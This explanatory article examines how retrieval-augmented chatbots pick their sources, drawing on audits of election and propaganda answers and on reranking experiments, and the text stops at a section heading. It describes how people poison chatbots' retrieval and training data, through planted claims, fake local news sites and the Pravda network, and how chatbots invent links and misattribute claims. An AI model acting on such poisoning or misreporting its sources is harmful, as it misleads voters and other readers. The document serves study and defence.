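# Designing chatbots to favour reliable sources, and whether this makes them epistemic authorities

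## What does it mean for a chatbot to favour reliable sources?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Many people now ask chatbots questions they once asked a teacher, a librarian or a public office. Some schools and governments that offer their own chatbots try to control where the answers come from. A chatbot favours reliable sources when its design makes its answers more likely to be based on documents whose statements are mostly true than on other documents about the same subject. Designers can limit the documents the chatbot searches, rank some of them higher, or train and instruct the model to use the more reliable source when documents conflict.

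### From question to citation

An LLM can answer from its training alone, using what it has learned about the world. This knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the well-known drawbacks. The knowledge is fixed when training ends, so it may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and even when an answer is correct, the model cannot point to the passage that supports it. The lack of a supporting passage is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to favour good sources, because the training text contained good and bad pages on the subject and the user cannot tell which of them shaped the answer.

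In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first finds documents and the model then writes its answer from them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service is state-funded but editorially independent. The university was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum, set for August 2026, on resuming talks about EU membership. Its archive holds 742 answers written by experts. The roughly 670 that bear on the EU form a curated corpus, a closed collection of vetted documents from which the chatbot may answer.

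Before any question arrives, a RAG system usually cuts its documents into passages, called chunks, and an encoder model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector too. Some systems rewrite the question first, because users type short, ambiguous questions that are worded differently from the documents. HyDE, a technique in the survey by Tang and colleagues, has the model write a hypothetical answer and searches with that instead, on the reasoning that a document looks more like an answer than like a question.

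The search then compares the question's vector *q* with the vector *d* of each passage. A common measure is the inner product, *q* · *d* = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + …, and the passages with the highest scores become candidates. Many systems also run an older keyword search, since exact matching is safer for proper names and identifiers. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out that similarity between vectors is only a rough guide to relevance. A slower and more accurate model therefore often re-ranks the candidates, and the system keeps only the best few because language models make poor use of long inputs.

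None of these scores measures reliability. A page that answers the exact question incorrectly can outrank an accurate page that covers the subject differently. A system that favours reliable sources therefore needs a way to account for reliability, which ordinary retrieval lacks, either when choosing documents or when ranking them.

In the writing step, the system usually places the chosen passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. This does not change the model's parameters, so the answer can still include things the model learned in training, even if the system restricts which documents it uses.

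When Evrópuvefur's system searches the web, the model writes the list of references as part of its answer. These references are generated text like the rest, so a reader would have to check whether each one supports the sentence it follows.

In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model's output, not a designer, sets the order of these steps. It determines whether to search, what query to use, and when to stop. Evrópuvefur's second mode works this way. It uses open web search, meaning it retrieves pages from the public internet without vetting them first, and the model controls both the queries and the choice of pages.

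### Four properties of an answer

People who call an answer "well sourced" may mean that it is true, that it has a citation, that the citation supports it, or that the cited source is reliable. An answer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the last day to register to vote in a town, and the correct date is 1 March.

| Answer | Page cited | What fails |
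|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The electoral office's page, which gives 8 March because of a typing error | The answer is false |
| 1 March | None | There is no citation |
| 1 March | The electoral office's page on polling hours, which mentions no deadline | The citation does not support the answer |
| 1 March | A gossip blog that is often wrong but has this date right | The source is unreliable |

The false answer shows that a reliable source can still mislead, since "mostly true" leaves room for error. When an answer has no citation, there is no cited source to check for reliability or for whether it supports the answer. The last three answers serve the voter equally well here, but they differ in whether the voter could confirm the date by following the link, and in how often a chatbot that works this way will be wrong over a thousand questions. Favouring reliable sources is a policy for reducing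 that error rate, and it does not guarantee that any single answer is correct.

Citations in real systems do fail in these separate ways. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 761,495 citations from ten LLMs with web search and scored each on several criteria, including whether the citing sentence matched the page and whether the type of source suited the subject. Of these, 22.2% failed only because the sentence did not match the page, and 19.8% failed only because the type of source was unsuitable. A checker that tested only for support would have passed all of that 19.8%. However, the suitability score only approximates reliability. It rates how well a category of source, such as official institution, research paper or blog, suits the subject of the question, and does not measure how often the particular page is right.

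In their clearest example, all ten models reached the same conclusion on a medical question about fish oil and vitamin A. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported its page accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs and misreported the page in 80% to 100% of those citations. A user who read only the answers could not have seen this difference in sourcing.

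*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between citing a document that supports a sentence and citing one that the model actually used to write it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to contain the same fact. The citation passes every check in the table, even though the page played no part in the answer. Better references are therefore weak evidence that a designer has changed what the chatbot's answers are based on.

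### Reliable, credible and vetted

In everyday speech, people use "reliable", "credible" and "vetted" as near synonyms, which causes much confusion about chatbots. A reliable source is one whose statements on a subject are mostly true, whether or not people believe it. Credibility is how believable a source seems to a reader or model. A vetted source is one that a person or organisation has checked and approved for a given use.

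A source can be credible, or believable, without being reliable. Einarsson and colleagues describe how a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

A vetted source can also become unreliable. Approval applies to a particular use at a particular time, so somebody has to renew it. Experts wrote the articles in the Evrópuvefur archive between 2011 and 2013, editors approved them, and nobody has updated them since. When reviewers examined the chatbot's answers in 2026, they flagged some of the cited articles as outdated. The original vetting may still have been careful, because the facts had changed since then.

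Reliability also varies with the subject, which a single ranking of websites from best to worst would not reflect. Seo and colleagues give the example of a personal blog, which may be a good source for a cooking question but a poor one for a medical question.

A designer can make a chatbot favour reliable sources only by using a proxy for reliability, such as a list of approved documents, a numerical score for each source, or a set of training examples in which somebody has marked the better source. Each proxy is only as good as the judgment of whoever made it. People also disagree about what makes a source trustworthy on political subjects, which Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge about their own study.

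### Why schools and public services

Companies also build chatbots that answer from a closed set of documents, such as a client's files or a product catalogue. In education and public information, though, the reliability of the sources matters a great deal, partly because users often cannot check the answer. A programmer who gets bad code usually finds out when the program fails, but a pupil who gets a wrong account of photosynthesis may not find out for years, if ever, because they don't know the subject well enough to spot the mistake. Users rarely open cited pages, which limits how much citations help. A search engine gives readers a list of links to compare, whereas a chatbot writes a single answer.

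The other reason is that an institution vouches for the answer. Einarsson and colleagues argue that citizens who ask a public service a contested political question expect it to vouch for the facts and the sources, not just give a plausible answer. Citizens often have little choice about which office to ask, just as pupils seldom choose their textbooks. A single answer based on a partisan blog can therefore damage the reputation of the whole service.

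Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the credibility of human experts depends on arrangements such as peer review and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. Textbooks and official guidance are commonly produced under such arrangements, so a chatbot that draws on them benefits from checks that a model's own sentences have not been through. Marchal and colleagues propose that libraries, universities and heritage organisations maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted material for AI systems to use as a reference.

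### Trust in the source, in the selector and in the chatbot

An epistemic authority is someone or something better placed than you to judge a subject, which gives you special reason to accept what they say. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, treats this status as relative to a particular person, subject and time, and distinguishes those who are better placed from those who are only believed to be. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an epistemic authority, though Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems are.

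A reader of a sourced chatbot can trust the source, the selector (whoever chose the source), and the chatbot itself, and a different kind of mistake would betray each kind of trust. Trusting the source means believing that the document's statements are mostly true. In Evrópuvefur's archive mode, this means trusting the experts who wrote the articles. Trusting the selector means believing that the choice was competent and fair and that someone keeps it current. An editor can betray this trust by leaving out a whole side of a debate, even if every remaining article is accurate. Trusting the chatbot means believing that it found the right passage, reported it without distortion, and added nothing false from its training.

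Readers will often be unable to separate their trust in the sources, in whoever selects them and in the chatbot. In the archive mode, the articles, the selection and the chatbot all carry one institution's name, so someone who says "I trust the university's service" may mean any of them. In the web mode, the pages come from strangers, and the model both picks them and words the answer, so trusting the selection largely means trusting the same system that writes the answer.

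Designers restrict or weight a chatbot's sources so that those sources deserve the reader's trust. The question is whether this also increases trust in the chatbot, and whether that would be bad. Relying on others cannot in itself be the problem because, as Marchal and colleagues note, no one has the time or ability to master every subject, and everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. The constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave, offers a usable standard. It allows for reliance on sources that a person cannot easily verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is suitably reliable and the person's trust is sensitive to that reliability.

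By that standard, more trust in the chatbot is welcome where better sources have made its answers more accurate, and harmful where the trust exceeds what the accuracy justifies. For example, a pupil might spend a term with a chatbot that answers from an approved textbook, and come to rely on it because the answers are good. When the pupil asks about something the book does not cover, the model answers from its training, in the same tone and layout. The pupil trusts this answer because the earlier ones were good, even though it does not draw on the textbook that made them so.

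## How good are the sources that general-purpose chatbots cite?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot search the open web rather than an approved textbook or archive, and each company's software picks the pages. Since 2024, journalists and researchers have audited these products by asking them a fixed set of questions and checking the answers by hand. Because the auditors measured different things, their percentages do not form a trend. Some checked whether a link led to the right page, while others looked at who ran the cited site or whether the answer repeated a falsehood.

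### Attributing the news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied a passage from each article, and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only passages for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The chatbots tended to guess when they could not answer accurately. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

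Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test. The test also measured only how well the tools could identify the source of text the researchers supplied, not which sources the tools would choose for an ordinary question.

Public broadcasters have run tests that are closer to ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists rated chatbot answers to 100 news questions in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger study, described in EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, drawn from questions audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated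 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The sourcing figures also combine missing citations, unsupported claims and unsuitable sources.

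The journalists judged a range of sources unsuitable. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. ChatGPT used a Reddit thread to explain why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD. When asked why Ukraine's president does not wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the same Czech site. Czech Radio said the Czech army's secret service had designated that site a spreader of Russian disinformation. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that the chatbots presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations without indicating that their credibility differed.

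Two features of the design make the 31% hard to apply to everyday use. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This probably steered the chatbots away from some weak sites, but it also introduced new kinds of error. For example, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, so it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The raters also worked for organisations with an interest in the result, including CBC/Radio-Canada, which is among the media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

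The chatbots improved between the two rounds. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have followed. When the EBU called for new rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

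A smaller piece of evidence comes from Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, which tested chatbots on news ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The EBU's journalists had noticed something similar a year earlier, when Perplexity listed 19 links under an answer that referred to only three of them.

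### Partisan sites in election answers

The November 2026 midterms prompted several audits of which sites chatbots cite. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the figures. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the answer itself named.

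For example, the website Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned organisation. A voter couldn't learn this from the sites' names and would have needed the reporting of the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local outlet that had looked into who ran them.

The rates ranged from 70.8% of answers for ChatGPT (17 of 24) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With only 24 answers per chatbot, the smaller gaps between chatbots mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so this difference need not reflect a political leaning in the models.

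NewsGuard counted citations and missing labels, not false statements. A partisan site can describe its candidate's tax plan accurately and still leave out whatever counts against the candidate. Readers who knew who owned the site would allow for this, but the chatbots almost never told them. NewsGuard benefits from the findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

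Two news organisations reported within weeks of each other that ChatGPT had cited websites posing as local news. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes tests by the US public broadcaster NPR. When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race, and NPR could not establish who runs them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a chatbot can search the open web without promoting this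 network.

The Washington Post looked at the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. According to the newspaper's figures, quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

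Weak sources do not always produce wrong answers. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors earlier models made, but still gave voters less complete information than state and local sources did.

### Chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda

A chatbot's high failure rate is easier to interpret when compared with a search engine's. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put the same questions to six chatbots and four search engines (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia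 had in fact shelled.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard. It counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative in any way, and a search page only if every relevant link repeated the narrative uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but this standard may make both look more reliable than they are. A search page passed if it had one good link, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it, and a chatbot could pass with a late caveat. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France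 to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and included no caveat until the sixth paragraph.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives and Microsoft Bing's failed on most, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 queries. According to NPR, a team at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries.

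These results seem to conflict with reports that chatbots pass on propaganda, such as Euronews' September 2026 article *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, which covered a finding by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. But a chatbot can cite a state outlet to refute it, so counting citations doesn't show how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. NPR found that AI answers and search links included state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, but the AI answers were more accurate. The sources may still matter, because Claude's unsuccessful answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

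The chatbots did well here and poorly with partisan sites, probably because fact-checkers publish corrections that a chatbot can find when a foreign state spreads a well-known falsehood. A flattering but accurate article about a congressional candidate gives fact-checkers nothing to correct, so the chatbot would have to investigate the site's owner to see anything wrong.

### How often do users meet these cases?

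Google objected that the questions NPR and NewsGuard used are rare and do not represent normal use. The objection has some force, because all 30 questions concerned known falsehoods and half of them assumed the falsehood was true. NewsGuard's election prompts likewise involved sites it had already identified as partisan. Such tests measure how a chatbot handles hard cases without measuring how often users encounter them.

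The EBU and BBC questions are a better guide to everyday use, but they varied widely in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Someone who mainly asks simple, settled questions will see far fewer errors than the overall figure suggests.

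Surveys show roughly how many people are exposed. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, cited by Advanced Television, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. A Pew survey from February 2026 found that 13% of US adults did, according to Novaknown. Neither survey shows what those people asked or which sources they received. A reliable estimate of exposure would require a random sample of users' conversations, which the companies hold. The auditors also did not measure whether anyone believed an answer or voted differently because of it.

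### How weak material gets in

A data void is a subject on which little good material exists. The term comes from research on search engines, but the problem also affects retrieval-augmented generation. If no reliable page addresses a question, an unreliable one ranks first by default. This is especially likely for narrow questions. Many newspapers cover inflation, but few will have compared what the candidates in one Michigan district say about it. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

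Chatbots can respond to a void by declining to answer, and they used to do this more often. In NewsGuard's yearly audits on news topics, chatbots refused to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Over the same period, the share of responses with false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The loss of refusals can explain only part of this increase. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and gave false information on 18%, so about 26% of their answers contained false information. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, the total would have risen only to 26%. The rest of the increase must have another cause, such as weak pages from the web or harder prompts.

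Some people deliberately fill voids with sites meant for machines to read, such as the Ballot Brief. The Kalamazoo Beacon labels its pages as news articles in its source code, which search software can read but visitors do not normally see. Fake local newspapers are older than this tactic. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on narratives from a Russian disinformation campaign whose sites, according to Lawfare, included the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". The chatbots repeated the campaign's claims in 181 of 570 responses, including 29 with a disclaimer.

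Others plant a single claim, as the journalist in Einarsson and colleagues' example did on a personal web page. The same thing happened in the US Senate race in Texas. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A newly invented claim starts in a data void, because for the first hours or days nobody has written a rebuttal. Brandt argues that a chatbot can give such a claim a credibility that no social media post could.

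### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how far deliberate manipulation of chatbots succeeds, and the main case is the Pravda network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that this group of pro-Kremlin websites covers 150 domains and has published about 3.6 million articles. The network only republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. In March 2025, NewsGuard argued that it targets AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming (Meduza, 2025). In NewsGuard's audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33.5% of the time, debunked them in just under half of cases, and otherwise gave inconclusive answers. Nukta reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

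In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. They ran the chatbots in Manchester and Bern at the same time, and repeated each prompt on four computers because answers vary between runs. Only 5% of responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (quoted in UTS, 2025). Ridl explains that the chatbots were more likely to draw on pro-Kremlin sites when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the references to gaps in the available information rather than to successful manipulation.

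The later study's method is easier to check, since it was published in detail and NewsGuard did not fully disclose its own. NewsGuard also has a commercial reason to find the problem large. But the later study used only 13 prompts, and the gap between 33.5% and 5% partly reflects the choice of questions and chatbots. Timing may also matter, because companies sometimes fix the failures that auditors publish, as Microsoft appears to have done after NPR's test. The later study included two prompts taken from NewsGuard, on whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social and whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. The first produced no references to Pravda sites, but a clean result on an old prompt is weak evidence about new ones.

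The two sides are also partly discussing different steps. Data voids explain what happens when a chatbot searches the web, whereas grooming in the strict sense works through training, before anyone asks a question. Newer evidence on training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data. The audit found Pravda content and further signs that models had taken it in. This makes grooming possible, but it does not show how much the content changes chatbots' answers. Pravda content can also reach chatbots indirectly through Wikipedia, which both chatbots and their developers use heavily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources.

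The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the harm comes through training, developers need to filter the data. If it comes from voids, reliable publishers need to cover the neglected subjects, or chatbots need to say that they have found nothing good. Wack and others found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers on such questions, which supports asking publishers to cover these subjects. Blocking the Pravda domains would leave the voids open, and a chatbot that still answered every question would use whichever site filled them next.

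## How can retrieval be restricted to vetted sources or weighted toward them?

To keep a chatbot from using whichever site fills a data void, a designer can control which documents reach the model. The strictest method is to search only a closed collection. Looser methods are to search only approved sites, to search every site except blocked ones, or to search the whole web and rank better sources higher. Ranking requires a score for each source, which people can set by hand or software can estimate from the documents. Training or instructing the model affects only how it uses the documents it receives.

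### Closed collections and allowed sites

If a chatbot retrieves only from a curated corpus, no outside page can enter the prompt, however closely it matches the question. The drawback is that no such corpus can answer every question, as Einarsson and colleagues point out.

A list of allowed domains limits a search to approved websites but covers every page on them, including pages added after the approval. AI companies offer this as a setting for developers who build on their models. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a filter that accepts up to 100 allowed domains. Its example limits a question about a diabetes drug to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. Allowing a domain also allows its subdomains, so a school that approves a university's site may let in student pages along with the research. The filter in Anthropic's *Web search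 tool* also accepts a path within a site, so the school could approve only one department's pages.

These filters have no effect when the model answers without searching. According to Anthropic, Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or the fundamentals of science. A pupil's question about photosynthesis is such a request, so a school could carefully compile a list of allowed sites and still get an answer that used none of them. Developers can instruct the model to search more readily. If it searches and no allowed page matches, Anthropic's tool returns no results, and the chatbot has to decline or answer from its training.

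Nobody can check every page when compiling a long list of sources, so compilers can use other institutions' judgments instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a list of 1,397 Japanese domains built this way. The researchers accepted domain types that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as go.jp for government and ac.jp for universities. They added 73 members of the national newspaper publishers' association, 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections. For each claim they checked, they took the top 30 search results, discarded those not on the list, and kept up to ten of the rest.

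Most of these tests establish that a site has an identifiable owner who can be held to account, not that its content is accurate. A listed company, for example, has a verified identity but also a reason to praise its own products. The Wikipedia rule is weaker still, since Wikipedia contributors have also cited Pravda sites. The list is also far too long for OpenAI's filter. If results are filtered after the search instead, and the first 30 are all from unlisted sites, the system finds nothing, even when a good page is in 31st place.

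### Blocked sites

Unlike a list of allowed domains, a list of blocked domains lets in sites that nobody has examined. This keeps coverage broad, and it works against known unreliable sites but does little against new ones. OpenAI allows only 100 domains on a blocked list, and the Pravda network has about 150, so the list can't cover the whole network unless many of those domains share a parent domain.

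A developer may also want to check that the filter works. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked sites had appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. The number ranged from 5 to 65 between runs. Another user could not reproduce the fault, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. One unexplained report is weak evidence of a general defect. The developer could check the filter only because OpenAI's interface has a field that lists every address the model consulted, including those it did not cite.

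### Reliability priors

A reliability prior is a number that somebody gives in advance to a source or type of source, to raise or lower its rank. It excludes nothing outright. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test a simple version:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Here sim(*q*, *d*) is the similarity between the question *q* and the document *d*, and λ(*s*) is the prior for the document's source type *s*. They chose the following values by hand for health information.

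| Source type | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

If a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and a government page has 0.60, ordinary retrieval ranks the blog post first. Multiplying each similarity by the source's prior gives the blog post 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the government page 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the government page now ranks first.

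Only the ratio between two priors affects the order. A government page ranks above a blog whenever its similarity is more than 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or about 56%, of the blog's. An advantage this large can put a page that does not answer the question above one that does. Suppose a user asks whether she can drink grapefruit juice with a particular hay fever tablet. A pharmacist's blog covers exactly this and has a similarity of 0.85, so it scores 0.425. A general government page about hay fever never mentions juice and has a similarity of only 0.48, but it scores 0.432 and comes first. If the system passes on only the top page, the model receives no information about juice.

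Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon limit this effect by applying the priors only to candidates that ordinary retrieval has already selected, three times as many as the system will keep. To return five documents, for example, the system re-ranks 15. This should keep out a wholly irrelevant government page, but it also excludes a good page that ordinary retrieval ranked 16th.

An allowed list is the extreme case of a prior, with λ = 1 for listed sites and λ = 0 for all others. A system can also use the numbers to sample documents instead of multiplying by them. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes random sampling in which more reliable documents are more likely to be drawn, as part of a defence against planted documents.

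### A test on 120 health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their priors on 120 health documents. Ten were false documents they had written to resemble the test questions closely and labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. They ran ten queries on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions, and looked at the first five results for each.

Precision at five, the share of the first five results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Across the ten queries, that is 36 relevant documents out of 50 instead of 24. The share of planted documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14. Four queries improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Every query returned at least one false document in its first five results, with or without the priors.

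So the priors improved relevance much more than safety, which is odd because they use no information about relevance. The researchers had marked documents as relevant by topic, independently of source type, so weighting by source can raise relevance only if the documents on the right topic happened to come from the higher-rated types. That might not be true of another collection. Removing false documents can account for at most two of the 12 extra relevant results.

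The priors may help explain why two queries got worse. A false document labelled user-generated has a prior of 0.40, which ranks it above an equally similar, honest document labelled AI-generated (0.30) or unknown (0.35). A collection of 120 documents may also contain too few good ones on a narrow subject to fill five places.

The test also favoured the method, because every false document carried a truthful label. An attacker who got a false document labelled as peer-reviewed would raise its prior from 0.30 to 0.95 and more than triple its score. The researchers also tested documents with inflated labels and found them harder to suppress. In practice, publishers often supply the evidence for their own labels. A system that relied on the news label in the Kalamazoo Beacon's source code might give that site the 0.75 prior for established news. Labels that depend on a registry's checks, such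 as go.jp, are harder to fake.

The researchers used only ten queries, did no significance testing, and describe the results as exploratory. A change of two places in 50 could easily be due to chance. They measured which documents were retrieved, but not whether a model wrote better answers from them. They also varied the priors on four of the queries. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.55 when the highest and lowest priors were 0.25 apart, and to 0.80 when the gap was 0.65 or 0.89. The exact values may therefore matter less than having a wide enough gap, but four queries are too few to be sure.

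### Better numbers for the prior

A single number for each source type does not account for the subject. Seo and colleagues rated citations on a scale that scores each combination of source type and subject separately, with a written reason for each score. For medical questions, government health agencies get 5, mainstream journalism 3, health companies 2, and forums and personal blogs 1. The companies score low despite their legal duty to disclose information, because they have a commercial interest in what they say about health. A designer could turn such a table into priors, but the chatbot would then have to identify the subject of each question correctly.

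Another option is to have a language model supply the scores. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested five models on 120 yes/no questions about subjects prone to misinformation, each with ten web pages from a mixture of prominent and obscure sites. Using all the pages, the models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, little better than chance. When each model scored the sources from their web addresses alone and answered from the highest-scoring page, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Choosing the page most relevant to the question instead made four of the five models less accurate, which supports measuring reliability separately from relevance.

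It is less clear what these scores measure. In a larger test, they agreed fairly well with PageRank, which rates a site by the links it receives from other important sites. Links are a sign of prominence. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can have a lower PageRank than a popular news aggregator, and that some official sites score poorly because few others link to them. A score based only on a site's web address might also be too high for a fake newspaper with a plausible name.

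Reliability scores can also change with use. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores the documents behind each answer and then adjusts their sources' reliability scores. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried a similar method, using feedback that required knowing the correct results in advance. Over ten queries, the prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the prior for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog had reached the top five. A low starting prior may therefore keep a source from ever ranking high enough for its prior to rise.

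### Estimating reliability from agreement

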